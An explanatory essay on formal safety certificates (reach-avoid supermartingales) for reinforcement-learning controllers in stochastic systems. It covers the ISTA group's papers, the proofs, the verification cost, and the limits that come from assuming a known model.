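# What Krishnendu Chatterjee's formal guarantees for learned controllers can and cannot offer AI safety

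## The researchers, the control problem and what a certificate proves

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, a function that chooses an action based on the current state of a system. Training runs the controller many times, scores each run with a numerical reward, and adjusts the controller to raise the average score. The controller is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its weights.

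A controller with a high average reward can still cause rare disasters. Suppose one controller earns 10 points on each of 999 runs and loses 100 points in a crash on the thousandth, for an average of 9.89. A second controller earns 9.8 points on every run and never crashes. A procedure that maximises expected reward will select the first. A heavier penalty for crashing would reverse this ranking, but it would not prove anything about how often the trained controller crashes. Similarly, Žikelić (2023) points out in *Automated Verification and Control of Infinite State Stochastic Systems* that tests can find faults but in general cannot guarantee that none remain.

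Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger, computer scientists at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), near Vienna, worked on this gap with two doctoral students, Đorđe Žikelić and Mathias Lechner. Their method trains a controller together with a certificate, which is a function on the system's states. Checking that this function has certain properties proves that the controlled system has at least a stated probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe region.

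### The group and its papers

The method comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses a mathematical description of a system to prove that the system meets a specification (a formal statement of which behaviour is acceptable). Within this field, Chatterjee studies systems that involve chance and opponents. He defended his thesis, *Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, at Berkeley in 2007 under Henzinger's supervision, according to the CV on the site of IST Austria, ISTA's former name. Such games are useful for analysing software. One player represents the program and the other its environment, so a winning strategy for the first player amounts to a program that behaves correctly whatever the environment does. Chatterjee has been at the institute since 2009 and a professor there since 2014, according to ISTA's *Chatterjee Group* page. In 2019 the European Research Council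 awarded him a grant to improve algorithms for probabilistic models (IST Austria, 2019), which paid for part of the work on certificates.

Henzinger has an equal part in that work and co-wrote every paper in the series. His background is in systems that mix continuous change with discrete switching, such as a thermostat-controlled heater. According to Academia Europaea's *Thomas Henzinger* page, his HyTech tool was the first model checker for such systems, meaning a program that examines a system's possible behaviours for violations of its specification.

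Žikelić studied mathematics at Cambridge, came to ISTA in 2018 and finished the thesis cited above in November 2023. Chatterjee supervised it with Petr Novotný of Masaryk University in Brno as co-supervisor. Henzinger sat on the committee, and Žikelić's acknowledgements credit him with a significant role in the doctorate. Much of the thesis concerns probabilistic programs, ordinary programs that also draw random numbers. The mathematics of the certificates comes from earlier work proving that such programs halt. ISTA's record of Lechner's thesis lists Henzinger as the supervisor. *Learning verifiable representations* (Lechner, 2022) covers the verification of neural networks more broadly, including networks that store their numbers at reduced precision. Žikelić and Lechner share first authorship of the first three papers in the series, which note that they contributed equally.

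Both have since left. Žikelić has been an assistant professor at Singapore Management University since January 2024, according to Žikelić's CV (2025). Žikelić still works on certificates and, in slides for the 2025 talk *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy*, also offers doctoral students a newer topic, monitoring agents built on language models. Lechner is co-founder and chief technology officer of Liquid AI and a research affiliate at MIT, according to Liquid AI's *Mathias Lechner* page. The company builds small language models that run on ordinary processors and portable devices, according to Lechner's own page.

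Randomness can enter a controlled system through the controller or through its surroundings, and the group studied these cases one at a time. Their 2021 paper dealt with controllers that are Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions rather than fixed numbers. Lechner explains in *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems* that these distributions usually have no upper or lower limit, so there is nearly always some draw of the weights that produces an unsafe action. The group therefore found a range of weights within which every action is safe, and discarded draws from outside it. The certificate in this case was a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave.

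The group then studied systems in which the randomness comes from the surroundings. In *Stability verification in stochastic control systems via neural network supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) proved that a system under a fixed controller reaches a chosen region with probability 1. Their certificate did not cover what the system might hit on the way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) added a guarantee about avoiding unsafe states in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, a paper for the AAAI conference of 2023 and the central paper here.

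Three more papers followed in 2023. *Learning provably stabilizing neural controllers for discrete-time stochastic systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) dropped the earlier stability work's assumption that a system can never leave the region once it is inside. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the approach. The third paper, written with Abhinav Verma, split long tasks into shorter ones, each with its own controller and certificate. Work has also continued without Chatterjee. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extended the certificates to a much larger family of specifications, including requirements such as returning to a charging station again and again.

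Žikelić and colleagues warn that unsafe behaviour in critical settings can be catastrophic, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. In their closing sentence, they describe AI safety and formal verification as fields that try to keep systems from behaving undesirably, and say that for this reason they know of no harm their work could do to society. This is a fairly narrow idea of AI safety, because it assumes that somebody has already said which states are undesirable and that the remaining job is to keep the system out of them.

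Žikelić has gone further in later writing. The thesis lists AI safety among Žikelić's main interests, and *Research Statement* (Žikelić, 2025) gives the goal as "guaranteed safe AI-enabled autonomy", meaning learned controllers for systems such as robots and vehicles, with formal proofs. All of these statements come from Žikelić alone or from the four authors jointly, and none gives Chatterjee's own view on advanced AI.

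### The control problem

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the system is in a state $x_t$, which is a list of numbers, for example the angle and speed of a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The controller $\pi$ takes the state and returns an action $u_t = \pi(x_t)$, here the force the motor applies. Chance contributes a disturbance $\omega_t$, a fresh draw at every step from a fixed probability distribution $d$. The dynamics $f$ then give the next state:

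$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, \omega_t).$$

The disturbance can stand for physical noise, such as gusts of wind. Žikelić and colleagues also use it for uncertainty about $f$, which people usually infer from data and get slightly wrong. In either case, the method needs $f$ and $d$ to be specified in advance.

It also needs two conditions on them that are standard in control theory. The set of possible states has to be closed and bounded, so a pendulum's speed, for instance, needs a ceiling. And $f$ has to have a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ that bounds how much the output can change per unit change in the input:

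$$\|f(a) - f(b)\| \le L\,\|a - b\| \quad \text{for all inputs } a \text{ and } b.$$

With $L = 2$, two inputs that differ by 0.01 lead to next states at most 0.02 apart. A function with a sudden jump has no such constant. The condition matters because a computer can test only finitely many states, and the constant limits how much the function can change between them.

What the group wants from the controller is a reach-avoid property: the system should reach a target region without first entering an unsafe region. A car that must get to its destination without leaving its lane is Žikelić and colleagues' own illustration. Write $T$ for the target, $U$ for the unsafe region and $X_0$ for the set of states in which the system may start. The requirement, for a probability $p$ that the user picks, is

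$$\mathbb{P}_{x_0}\big[\text{some } x_t \in T \text{ and no } x_s \in U \text{ for } s \le t\big] \ge p \quad \text{for every } x_0 \in X_0.$$

The probability in this formula ranges over disturbances only, and the inequality has to hold for each starting state separately, so good results from many starting states cannot make up for a bad result from one. The formula sets no deadline for reaching the target and does not constrain the system after it first gets there. For example, a car that reaches the target and then runs off the road still satisfies the formula. The group's papers on stability cover keeping a system in the target region once it has arrived.

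### Four conditions on one function

Control theorists have long used Lyapunov functions for such proofs about deterministic systems. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, something like an energy, that falls at every step, so a system that starts below a given level stays below it. This argument fails when there are random disturbances, because a single gust of wind can push the number up.

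The group's replacement asks only that the number fall on average, and puts a wide gap between the values at the start and the values in the unsafe region. Probability theorists call a random process a supermartingale if its expected next value is never above its present value, and so the certificate has the name reach-avoid supermartingale, or RASM. It is a continuous function $V$ from states to real numbers that satisfies four conditions:

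1. $V(x) \ge 0$ at every state.
2. $V(x) \le 1$ at every starting state.
3. $V(x) \ge \frac{1}{1-p}$ at every unsafe state.
4. There is a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, from every state outside the target where $V(x) \le \frac{1}{1-p}$, the expected value of $V$ one step later is at most $V(x) - \varepsilon$.

One can picture $V$ as height. The system starts on low ground, the unsafe region lies on a plateau, and the controller moves downhill on average until it reaches the target. The plateau's height, $\frac{1}{1-p}$, rises with the certainty the user wants, from 10 at $p = 0.9$ to 100 at $p = 0.99$ and 10,000 at $p = 0.9999$. At $p = 1$ this expression is undefined, so the method cannot be used to prove that the system will avoid an unsafe region with certainty. It covers $p = 1$ only when there is no unsafe region and the system only has to reach the target.

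A RASM combines two existing methods in one function that covers both safety and reaching the target. Chatterjee and colleagues trace the plateau to stochastic barrier functions, which prove that a system probably stays safe but not that it reaches its target. The strict fall by $\varepsilon$ comes from ranking supermartingales, which prove that a system reaches its target with probability 1 but don't cover safety.

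### Why the conditions suffice

Here $\lambda$ stands for $\frac{1}{1-p}$. The proof uses a sequence $X_0, X_1, X_2, \dots$ that records the value of $V$ along a single run of the system. If the system reaches the target before $V$ reaches $\lambda$, the sequence drops to 0 and stays there. If $V$ reaches $\lambda$ or more first, the sequence stays at $\lambda$ from then on.

The record is a supermartingale because condition 4 makes its expected next value smaller than its present one before it freezes, and it does not change afterwards. Freezing can only lower a value, so the inequality still holds.

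Next, the record must freeze at some point. Žikelić and colleagues derive this from a classical theorem that every non-negative supermartingale converges to a limit with probability 1, but it also follows from simple arithmetic. The record starts at 1 or below, loses at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average until it freezes, and can never go below 0, so the expected number of steps before it freezes is at most $1/\varepsilon$. With probability 1, then, each run ends either in the target or at height $\lambda$.

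It remains to bound how often the second ending occurs. For any non-negative supermartingale and any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{P}\Big[\sup_{i \ge 0} X_i \ge \lambda\Big] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[X_0]}{\lambda}.$$

The left side is the probability that the record ever gets as high as $\lambda$. To see why the bound holds, suppose that a fraction $q$ of runs get that high, and stop each one at that moment. Those runs contribute at least $q\lambda$ to the average value of the record, and the others contribute at least 0. But the average of a supermartingale cannot rise above its starting value, so $q\lambda \le \mathbb{E}[X_0]$, and dividing by $\lambda$ gives the inequality.

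Let $\lambda = \frac{1}{1-p}$. The record starts at 1 or below by condition 2, so the probability that it ever reaches $\lambda$ is at most $1-p$. The system cannot enter the unsafe region unless the record reaches $\lambda$, by condition 3. Runs in which the record never reaches $\lambda$ therefore stay out of the unsafe region, and all of them end in the target except for a set of probability 0. The probability of success is therefore at least $p$.

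This argument uses expected values, as reinforcement learning does, but it yields more because condition 4 has to hold at each relevant state separately, including states the system will hardly ever visit. A controller therefore cannot make up for a bad move in one part of the state space with good moves elsewhere.

### A walk on twelve positions

A small example shows how the certificate works. A token moves among positions 0 to 11, starting at 1. At each step it goes down by one with probability 0.6 and up by one with probability 0.4. The target is 0, and positions 10 and 11 are unsafe. There is no controller to train here; we can imagine that it is already fixed and produces these odds.

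Try $V(x) = x$, the position itself. It is never negative, and it equals 1 at the start. At the unsafe positions it is at least 10, so condition 3 holds with $\frac{1}{1-p} = 10$, which means $p = 0.9$. For condition 4, the expected position after one step from $x$ is

$$0.6\,(x-1) + 0.4\,(x+1) = x - 0.2,$$

so $V$ falls by 0.2 on average from every position between 1 and 10. (Condition 4 applies at 10 as well, since $V$ is exactly 10 there, and this is why the walk needs a position 11 to step up to. What happens at 11 makes no difference, because the token has already failed.) All four conditions hold, and the token reaches 0 without touching 10 with probability at least 90%. The accounting argument also gives a time: the walk ends, one way or the other, within $1/0.2 = 5$ steps on average.

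This walk is simple enough to solve exactly, as an instance of the old problem of the gambler's ruin. The probability of reaching 10 before 0 is

$$\frac{1.5 - 1}{1.5^{10} - 1} \approx 0.0088,$$

where 1.5 is the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. The true probability of success is about 99.1%. The certificate is sound, since the truth is no worse than it promises, but it is loose. It allows for a failure in one run out of ten, when the real rate is less than one in a hundred.

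Most of the slack comes from the choice of $V$. A straight line rises too slowly towards the unsafe end, which the token rarely reaches. The curve $V(x) = (1.4^x - 1)/0.4$ also equals 0 at the target and 1 at the start and falls on average at every step, but it reaches about 69.8 at position 10. It therefore certifies a success probability of about 98.6% for the same walk. Replacing 1.4 with numbers closer to 1.5 brings the certified figure arbitrarily close to 99.1%. At exactly 1.5, the average fall is zero, so condition 4 fails.

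The choice of $V$ can also decide whether there is a proof at all. If the odds are reversed, so that the token goes up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4, its position rises by 0.2 per step on average, and $V(x) = x$ is not a certificate for any $p$. The token still reaches 0 safely about 66% of the time, and the curve $V(x) = (1 - 0.65^x)/0.35$, which flattens as $x$ increases, certifies 64.5%. Someone who tried only the straight line would learn nothing about how likely the token is to reach 0 safely. With twelve positions, one can find a good curve by hand. For a pendulum or a vehicle, where the states form a continuum and the controller is itself a neural network, the group trains a second neural network to serve as $V$.

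## How the certificate is learned and checked, and why the cost grows with dimension

Žikelić and colleagues use two procedures, a learner and a verifier. The learner trains two neural networks, the controller $\pi$ and a candidate certificate $V$, until the candidate roughly satisfies the RASM conditions at a finite set of states. The verifier then tries to prove that the candidate satisfies them at every state. If the proof fails at some states, those states go back to the learner as counterexamples.

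The learner can be imprecise because the guarantee depends only on the verifier's check. It estimates averages from random samples, and its training is not guaranteed to converge. A bad candidate wastes time but cannot produce a false certificate.

### The learner-verifier loop

Training two networks at once can be unstable, so the loop first trains the controller alone, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward is 1 for each step in the target and −1 for each step in the unsafe region.

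The learner then trains both networks together by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the pair violates the conditions. At starting states the loss counts any excess of $V$ over 1, and at unsafe states any shortfall below $\frac{1}{1-p}$. At states outside the target it counts

$$\max\Big\{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V\big(f(x,\pi(x),\omega_i)\big) - V(x) + \tau K,\; 0\Big\},$$

where $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_N$ are random draws of the disturbance and $\tau K$ is a safety margin that the verifier needs. Both networks appear in this term, so training can reduce it either by reshaping $V$ or by changing what the controller does at $x$. The loss also penalises large Lipschitz constants, because they force the verifier to use a finer grid. Nobody has to train for or check the condition that $V$ is never negative, since the last layer of the certificate network can only output positive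 numbers.

Next, the verifier checks each state in a grid. If every check succeeds, the loop ends and returns the controller with a guarantee of at least $p$. Otherwise, the loop adds the counterexamples to the training states, refines the grid and trains again. If it reaches its time limit before every check succeeds, it returns "unknown". A safe controller can also get this result, either because the learner never found a suitable $V$ or because the grid was still too coarse.

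The same loop can verify an existing controller. In that case the learner leaves the controller's weights alone and trains only the certificate.

### Bounding an expected value with intervals

The fourth condition, that $V$ falls on average, is the hard one to check. It involves the expected value of one neural network applied to the output of another, which has no formula. Sampling would only estimate this value, and a proof needs an upper bound on it.

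The verifier bounds the network's output using interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges of values instead of single values. For example, a neuron might compute $\max(0,\, 2a - 3b + 1)$, where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and $b$ between −1 and 2. Then $2a$ lies in $[0, 2]$ and $-3b$ in $[-6, 3]$, so $2a - 3b + 1$ lies in $[-5, 6]$ and the output in $[0, 6]$. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range that contains every output the network can produce from the given input ranges.

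To bound the expected value of $V$ at the next state, the verifier divides the set of possible disturbances into cells. It finds an upper limit on this value for each cell, multiplies each limit by the cell's probability, and adds up the results. Suppose the disturbance $\omega$ lies between −1 and 1 with a triangular distribution that peaks at 0, and $V$ at the next state is $2 + \omega$, so its true expected value is 2. Four cells of equal width have probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 and upper limits 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, which gives a bound of 2.25, while eight cells of equal width give a bound of 2.125.

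These bounds are always valid but can be loose, because interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. If two neurons both have the same value $a$ from $[0, 1]$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the method returns $[-1, 1]$, although the answer is always 0.

The verifier also uses intervals to check the conditions on starting and unsafe states. These conditions don't involve an expected value, so it can bound $V$ directly over a whole grid cell.

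### From grid points to every state

The verifier can bound the expected value at one state at a time, but there are infinitely many states. It therefore chooses a grid such that every state lies within a distance $\tau$, called the mesh, of some grid point. (Distance here means the sum of the differences in each coordinate.) At each relevant grid point $\tilde{x}$ it checks that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(f(\tilde{x}, \pi(\tilde{x}), \omega))\big] < V(\tilde{x}) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big),$$

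where $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the controller. The user supplies $L_f$, and the verifier computes the other two from the networks' weights.

The extra margin $\tau K$ covers the states between grid points. Let $x$ be any state within $\tau$ of $\tilde{x}$, and apply the same disturbance at both:

- The controller's actions at the two states differ by at most $L_\pi \tau$, so the inputs to the dynamics differ by at most $(L_\pi + 1)\tau$.
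- The next states then differ by at most $L_f(L_\pi + 1)\tau$, and the values of $V$ there by at most $L_V L_f(L_\pi + 1)\tau$.
- The present value $V(x)$ can be lower than $V(\tilde{x})$ by at most $L_V \tau$.

The last two differences add up to $\tau K$. So if $V$ falls by more than $\tau K$ on average at the grid point, it still falls at $x$. The $\varepsilon$ in the fourth condition is the smallest amount by which the average fall exceeds $\tau K$ at any grid point.

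### What the grid costs

For example, suppose $L_V = 5$, $L_f = 1$ and $L_\pi = 5$, and that the smallest expected decrease in $V$ at any grid point checked is 0.1. Then $K = 5 \times (1 \times 6 + 1) = 35$, and the mesh has to be below $0.1/35$, or about 0.0029.

In $d$ dimensions, the centre of a grid cell with side $h$ is $dh/2$ away from each corner, so the spacing can be at most $2\tau/d$. For a state space that is a cube with sides of length 1, this gives:

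| State dimensions | Grid spacing | Points along each side | Points in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0029 | 350 | 120,000 |
| 4 | 0.0014 | 700 | 2.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 6 | 0.00095 | 1,050 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that checked a million points per second would need about an eighth of a second in two dimensions, nearly three days in four, and more than 40,000 years in six. Even a rigid object moving freely in space has twelve dimensions, counting its position, its orientation and how fast each is changing.

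Better constants are of limited help. Halving $K$ divides the number of points by $2^d$. In six dimensions this is a factor of 64, which still leaves about $2 \times 10^{16}$ points.

The ISTA verifier checks a certificate on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The main alternative to certificates, which is to approximate the continuous system by a finite model and analyse that, has the same problem. Abate (2025) argues in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that certificates could mitigate this growth because they avoid building the finite model. That is true of the certificate itself, but the ISTA verifier still needs a grid to check it. A RASM does have another advantage, which is that it covers runs of any length, whereas the error of a finite approximation accumulates with every time step.

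### Three tasks with two state variables

All three tasks in the AAAI paper have two-dimensional states. The first is a linear system with a limit on the size of its control action. The second is an inverted pendulum, restricted to angles within 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) of upright. It is unsafe when it leans far over and is still falling outwards. In the third, an agent must reach the middle of a square without hitting an obstacle above or below it. Both networks have two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run had a three-hour limit.

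No existing method offered the same kind of guarantee, so Žikelić and colleagues built a baseline from their earlier stability method. It is trained without accounting for safety, and its safety bound is whatever can be calculated afterwards from the certificate's values in the unsafe region.

A second experiment tested repair by giving PPO only 20 rounds of initial training instead of 100, then running the loop twice, once with the controller's weights frozen and once with both networks trainable. The table gives the highest success probability that each method certified.

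| Task | Baseline | RASM | Repair, controller frozen | Repair, both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | Failed | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | Failed | Failed |
| Collision avoidance | Failed | 90.4% | Failed | 80.9% |

The comparison with the baseline supports the paper's central idea of training for safety and for reaching the target at the same time. In the repair experiments, the loop certified nothing on any task when the controller's weights were frozen. When both networks could change, it succeeded on two tasks within four rounds. It could not repair the poorly trained pendulum controller in seven rounds, so the method evidently needs a decent controller to start from.

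The linear system got a higher bound in the repair experiment (96.7%) than after the full initial training (93.3%). This suggests that a certified bound depends partly on how the search for a certificate went, not only on how good the controller is.

### Chaining controllers for longer tasks

One way to handle a harder task is to split it into smaller ones. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called CLAPS. The user writes the task in a formal language that combines reach-avoid requirements with "then" and "or". CLAPS turns this into a graph whose nodes are regions of the state space and whose edges are separate reach-avoid tasks. It trains a controller and a RASM for each edge it needs and picks the route with the best overall guarantee.

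In the test task, Stochastic Nine Rooms, an agent has to cross a three-by-three grid of rooms from one corner to the opposite one without touching a wall, while random noise disturbs each step. The state is again two-dimensional, just the agent's position. A single controller trained for the whole journey occasionally hit a wall, and the loop ran out of time without certifying anything. When the group split the task into smaller pieces, called edges, and allowed four hours for each, the loop certified nine edges, with bounds between 57.7% and 75.1%.

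The best route used three controllers, and its bound comes from multiplying theirs:

$$0.723 \times 0.615 \times 0.745 \approx 0.331.$$

The paper reports 33.0%, and rounding presumably explains the difference. Multiplying the probabilities is valid because each certificate covers every state in its starting region. Wherever the first controller leaves the agent in the second's starting region, the second has at least a 61.5% chance of success.

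The result is a lower bound on the success rate, so the agent may fail less often than two times in three. In the runs that Žikelić and colleagues plotted, the three controllers never hit a wall.

Chaining replaces one hard search with several easier ones, but the resulting guarantee is weaker. A longer route through five of the certified edges would have guaranteed only 19.5%. Ten controllers certified at 90% each would together guarantee about 35%, and each would need almost 99% for the whole chain to guarantee 90%. Chaining also doesn't reduce the dimension, because every piece has the same state variables as the whole.

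A sharper theorem in the CLAPS paper is meant to recover some of this loss. Let $\lambda$ be the height of the plateau and $\Delta$ the furthest the system can move in one step. Since $V$ can rise by at most $L_V \Delta$ per step, the system needs at least about $N = (\lambda - 1)/(L_V \Delta)$ steps to climb from 1 to $\lambda$. If $V$ also shrinks on average by a factor $\gamma < 1$ at each step, the bound on the failure probability falls from $1/\lambda$ to $\gamma^N/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 100$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_V = 5$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the guarantee rises from 99% to 99.86%.

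The gain is probably smaller in practice. The verifier proves only that $\gamma = 1 - \delta/\lambda$, where $\delta$ is the smallest margin left over at any grid point. Reaching $\gamma = 0.99$ at $\lambda = 100$ would require $\delta = 1$, which is the most $V$ could fall from a starting state. With $\delta = 0.1$, the guarantee rises only from 99% to about 99.18%.

### Later work on scaling

High probabilities require a very fine mesh even in two dimensions. $V$ must rise from 1 at the starting states to $\frac{1}{1-p}$ at the unsafe ones, so its Lipschitz constant $L_V$ is at least $\frac{1}{1-p} - 1$ divided by the distance between the starting and unsafe states. If they are one unit apart, $p = 0.9999$ requires $L_V$ to be at least 9,999. The average decrease in $V$ from a starting state cannot exceed 1, because $V$ is at most 1 there and never negative. The mesh therefore has to be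 finer than about 1/10,000, with at least a hundred million points on a unit square.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, avoid this by training the network to represent the logarithm of a RASM. The network's output then only has to rise from 0 to $\log\frac{1}{1-p}$, which is about 9.2 at $p = 0.9999$ and 13.8 at $p = 0.999999$. The condition that the certificate falls becomes somewhat harder to satisfy, since it now concerns $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp V]$, which is never smaller than $\mathbb{E}[V]$. Badings and colleagues found that the smaller output range more than makes up for this.

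They also computed tighter Lipschitz constants, because finding the smallest valid constant of a neural network is intractable and earlier verifiers had used loose upper bounds. They then refined the grid only around points where a finer grid could turn a failed check into a success. Together these changes let them certify probabilities as high as 99.9999%. The changes greatly reduce the computation needed for each dimension, but a grid covering the state space still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

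Another approach replaces plain intervals with tighter bounds. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN bound each layer's output by linear functions of the input, which preserves some of the relationships that intervals lose. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifiers split the problem into cases. Control theorists have applied such verifiers to Lyapunov functions for deterministic systems, which are easier to check because there is no expected value to bound.

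*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) extended the method to systems that evolve continuously instead of in steps. A discrete-time certificate proves nothing about what happens between steps. The continuous-time version replaces the expected change over one step with the expected rate of change at each instant, and can also certify that the system stays in the target. When a cell fails the check, the verifier splits it in half along each of the $d$ dimensions and tries again, so every split produces $2^d$ new cells.

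They tested this on two systems, both two-dimensional and both with a controller fixed in advance. For a pendulum, each verification took 14.9 seconds on average, and training the certificate needed about three verifications. For a pair of randomly fluctuating quantities of a type common in financial mathematics, each took 21.1 seconds, and training needed about eleven. These times are short, but they do not cover the harder task of training the controller along with the certificate.

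The certificate may not need its own training. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate a value function, which gives the expected total future reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. If the only reward comes from reaching the target, this value tends to rise as the controller gets closer, so subtracting it from a constant gives a function that tends to fall. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward and under some further assumptions, this function is a valid certificate for a controller that meets its specification with probability 1. The theorem covers a wide family of specifications and both finite and continuous state spaces.

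The experiments used a maze of 20 by 20 cells with known transition probabilities, where the value function can be computed exactly. For each of eight specifications, Abate and colleagues tested one controller that satisfied it and one that did not. Their check accepted the certificate for every controller that met its specification and rejected it for every one that did not. PRISM, an established model checker, agreed in all cases. In a continuous state space, a neural network would have to approximate the value function. Reinforcement learning could then supply the candidate certificate, but someone would still have to verify it at every state.

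## The assumption of a known model, and how other safe reinforcement learning methods differ

A certificate is a proof about a mathematical model of a system. If the real system behaves differently from the model, the proof may not apply to it, and neither the learner nor the verifier checks whether the two match.

### What the user has to supply

Before the loop starts, the user must supply the dynamics $f$, their Lipschitz constant $L_f$, the distribution $d$ of the disturbances and a closed and bounded state space. The proof assumes these are all correct. If the user's $L_f$ is too low, for instance, the margin $\tau K$ does not cover the states between grid points, and the verifier can accept a false certificate.

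A bounded state space does not guarantee that the Lipschitz constant $L_f$ exists. In their paper on chained controllers, Žikelić and colleagues write that every continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a Lipschitz constant, but the square root on the interval from 0 to 1 has none, because its slope grows without limit near 0. The error does not affect their method, which takes $L_f$ as an input.

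Because each disturbance is drawn independently, the model cannot represent a gust of wind that lasts several steps unless the modeller includes the wind in the state. For the interval calculation, Žikelić and colleagues also require that the disturbances either have a bounded range or consist of independent one-dimensional parts.

The controller also has to receive the exact state. For example, a controller for a pendulum gets the pendulum's true angle and speed, not a camera image from which it would have to infer them.

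Training also requires the derivatives of $f$, because adjusting the controller by gradient descent involves calculating how a small change in the action changes the next state. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, counts known and differentiable dynamics among the strong assumptions that limit such methods in open-ended settings.

### When random disturbances stand for model error

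Žikelić and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody knows $f$ exactly by saying that the random disturbance can also stand for errors in the model. This works if the errors behave like noise with the distribution $d$, but many don't. A motor that is 5% weaker than its data sheet specifies is weaker at every step, so its errors push the system the same way each time instead of averaging out. The user could choose a wider distribution, but the certificate would still depend on that choice being right.

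The token on twelve positions shows that a wrong distribution can invalidate a guarantee. Suppose someone believes that the token steps up with probability 0.4 and certifies 90% success with $V(x) = x$. If the real probability is 0.45, the position still falls on average and the guarantee holds. If it is 0.55, the token reaches the target safely only 79% of the time.

The sharper curve $V(x) = (1.4^x - 1)/0.4$ certified 98.6% for the same walk, but a certificate whose bound is close to the truth leaves little room for error in the model. The curve stops falling on average once the probability of stepping up reaches 5/12, or about 0.417, whereas the straight line keeps falling until 0.5.

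One response is to replace the assumed distribution with a sample of recorded disturbances, as Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) do in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. In one version of their method, they look for a barrier function that meets its conditions for every disturbance in the sample, then use statistical learning theory to bound how often a new disturbance would violate those conditions. The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps and holds only with a chosen level of confidence, since the sample may be unrepresentative. The method still needs the exact $f$, and the recorded disturbances must come from the distribution the system will meet in use.

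### How much error a certificate tolerates

A certificate does have some tolerance for a wrong $f$. Suppose that, from the same state and with the same action and disturbance, the real next state is always within a distance $\delta$ of the modelled one. Write $f^*$ for the real dynamics. The values of $V$ at the two next states differ by at most $L_V\delta$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(f^*(x,\pi(x),\omega))\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[V(f(x,\pi(x),\omega))\big] + L_V\delta \le V(x) - (\varepsilon - L_V\delta).$$

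The other three RASM conditions do not involve the dynamics, so if $L_V\delta < \varepsilon$, $V$ is still a RASM for the real system, with the same success probability $p$ and a smaller average fall. If $L_V\delta$ equals $\varepsilon$, the system might never reach its target, but its probability of entering the unsafe region is still at most $1-p$.

Žikelić and colleagues observed an upper bound of 5 on $L_V$ in the Nine Rooms task. If $L_V = 5$ and we suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the model's error has to stay below $0.05/5 = 0.01$ at every step, which is a tenth of the 0.1 that the agent can move at most in one step.

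The grid uses up the same slack as model error. In the earlier grid example, $V$ fell by at least 0.1 at every grid point and $K$ was 35, so a mesh of 0.0029 left almost nothing for model error. Halving the mesh leaves $\varepsilon = 0.05$ but quadruples the number of grid points in two dimensions. Even an infinitely fine grid would raise the tolerable model error only to 0.02.

Higher guarantees leave less room, for the same reason that they need a finer grid: $V$ has to rise more steeply, but its average fall from a starting state still cannot exceed 1. If the starting and unsafe states are a distance $D$ apart, this argument never covers an error above

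$$\delta = \frac{(1-p)\,D}{p}.$$

With $D = 1$, that is about 0.11 for $p = 0.9$, 0.01 for $p = 0.99$ and 0.0001 for $p = 0.9999$. The logarithmic certificates of Badings and others should help here as well as with the grid, because their Lipschitz constants can be much smaller.

Small sensor errors have a similar effect. If the controller receives a state within a distance $s$ of the true one, the expected value of $V$ at the next step changes by at most $L_V L_f L_\pi s$. With $L_f = 1$ and $L_\pi = 5$, as in the grid example, $s$ has to be below $0.05/25 = 0.002$. If no sensor measures one of the state variables, there may be no small bound $s$ on the error.

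### How rare model failures add up

A real system may match its model closely for hours and then meet something the model leaves out, such as a patch of ice. If this happens with probability at most $\eta$ at each step, whatever has happened before, then the model holds for $n$ steps in a row with probability at least $(1-\eta)^n$.

Under a 90% certificate, a run can become unsafe within $n$ steps in two ways. Either the modelled system would have become unsafe too, which has probability at most 0.1, or the model has failed. Adding these probabilities gives

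$$\mathbb{P}[\text{safe for } n \text{ steps}] \ge 0.9 - \big(1 - (1-\eta)^n\big).$$

With $\eta = 0.0001$, the bound is about 80% at 1,000 steps and 27% at 10,000, and it reaches zero at about 23,000. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 38 minutes to run that many steps. A guarantee that the controller stays safe forever in the model therefore guarantees nothing about a long enough run in reality.

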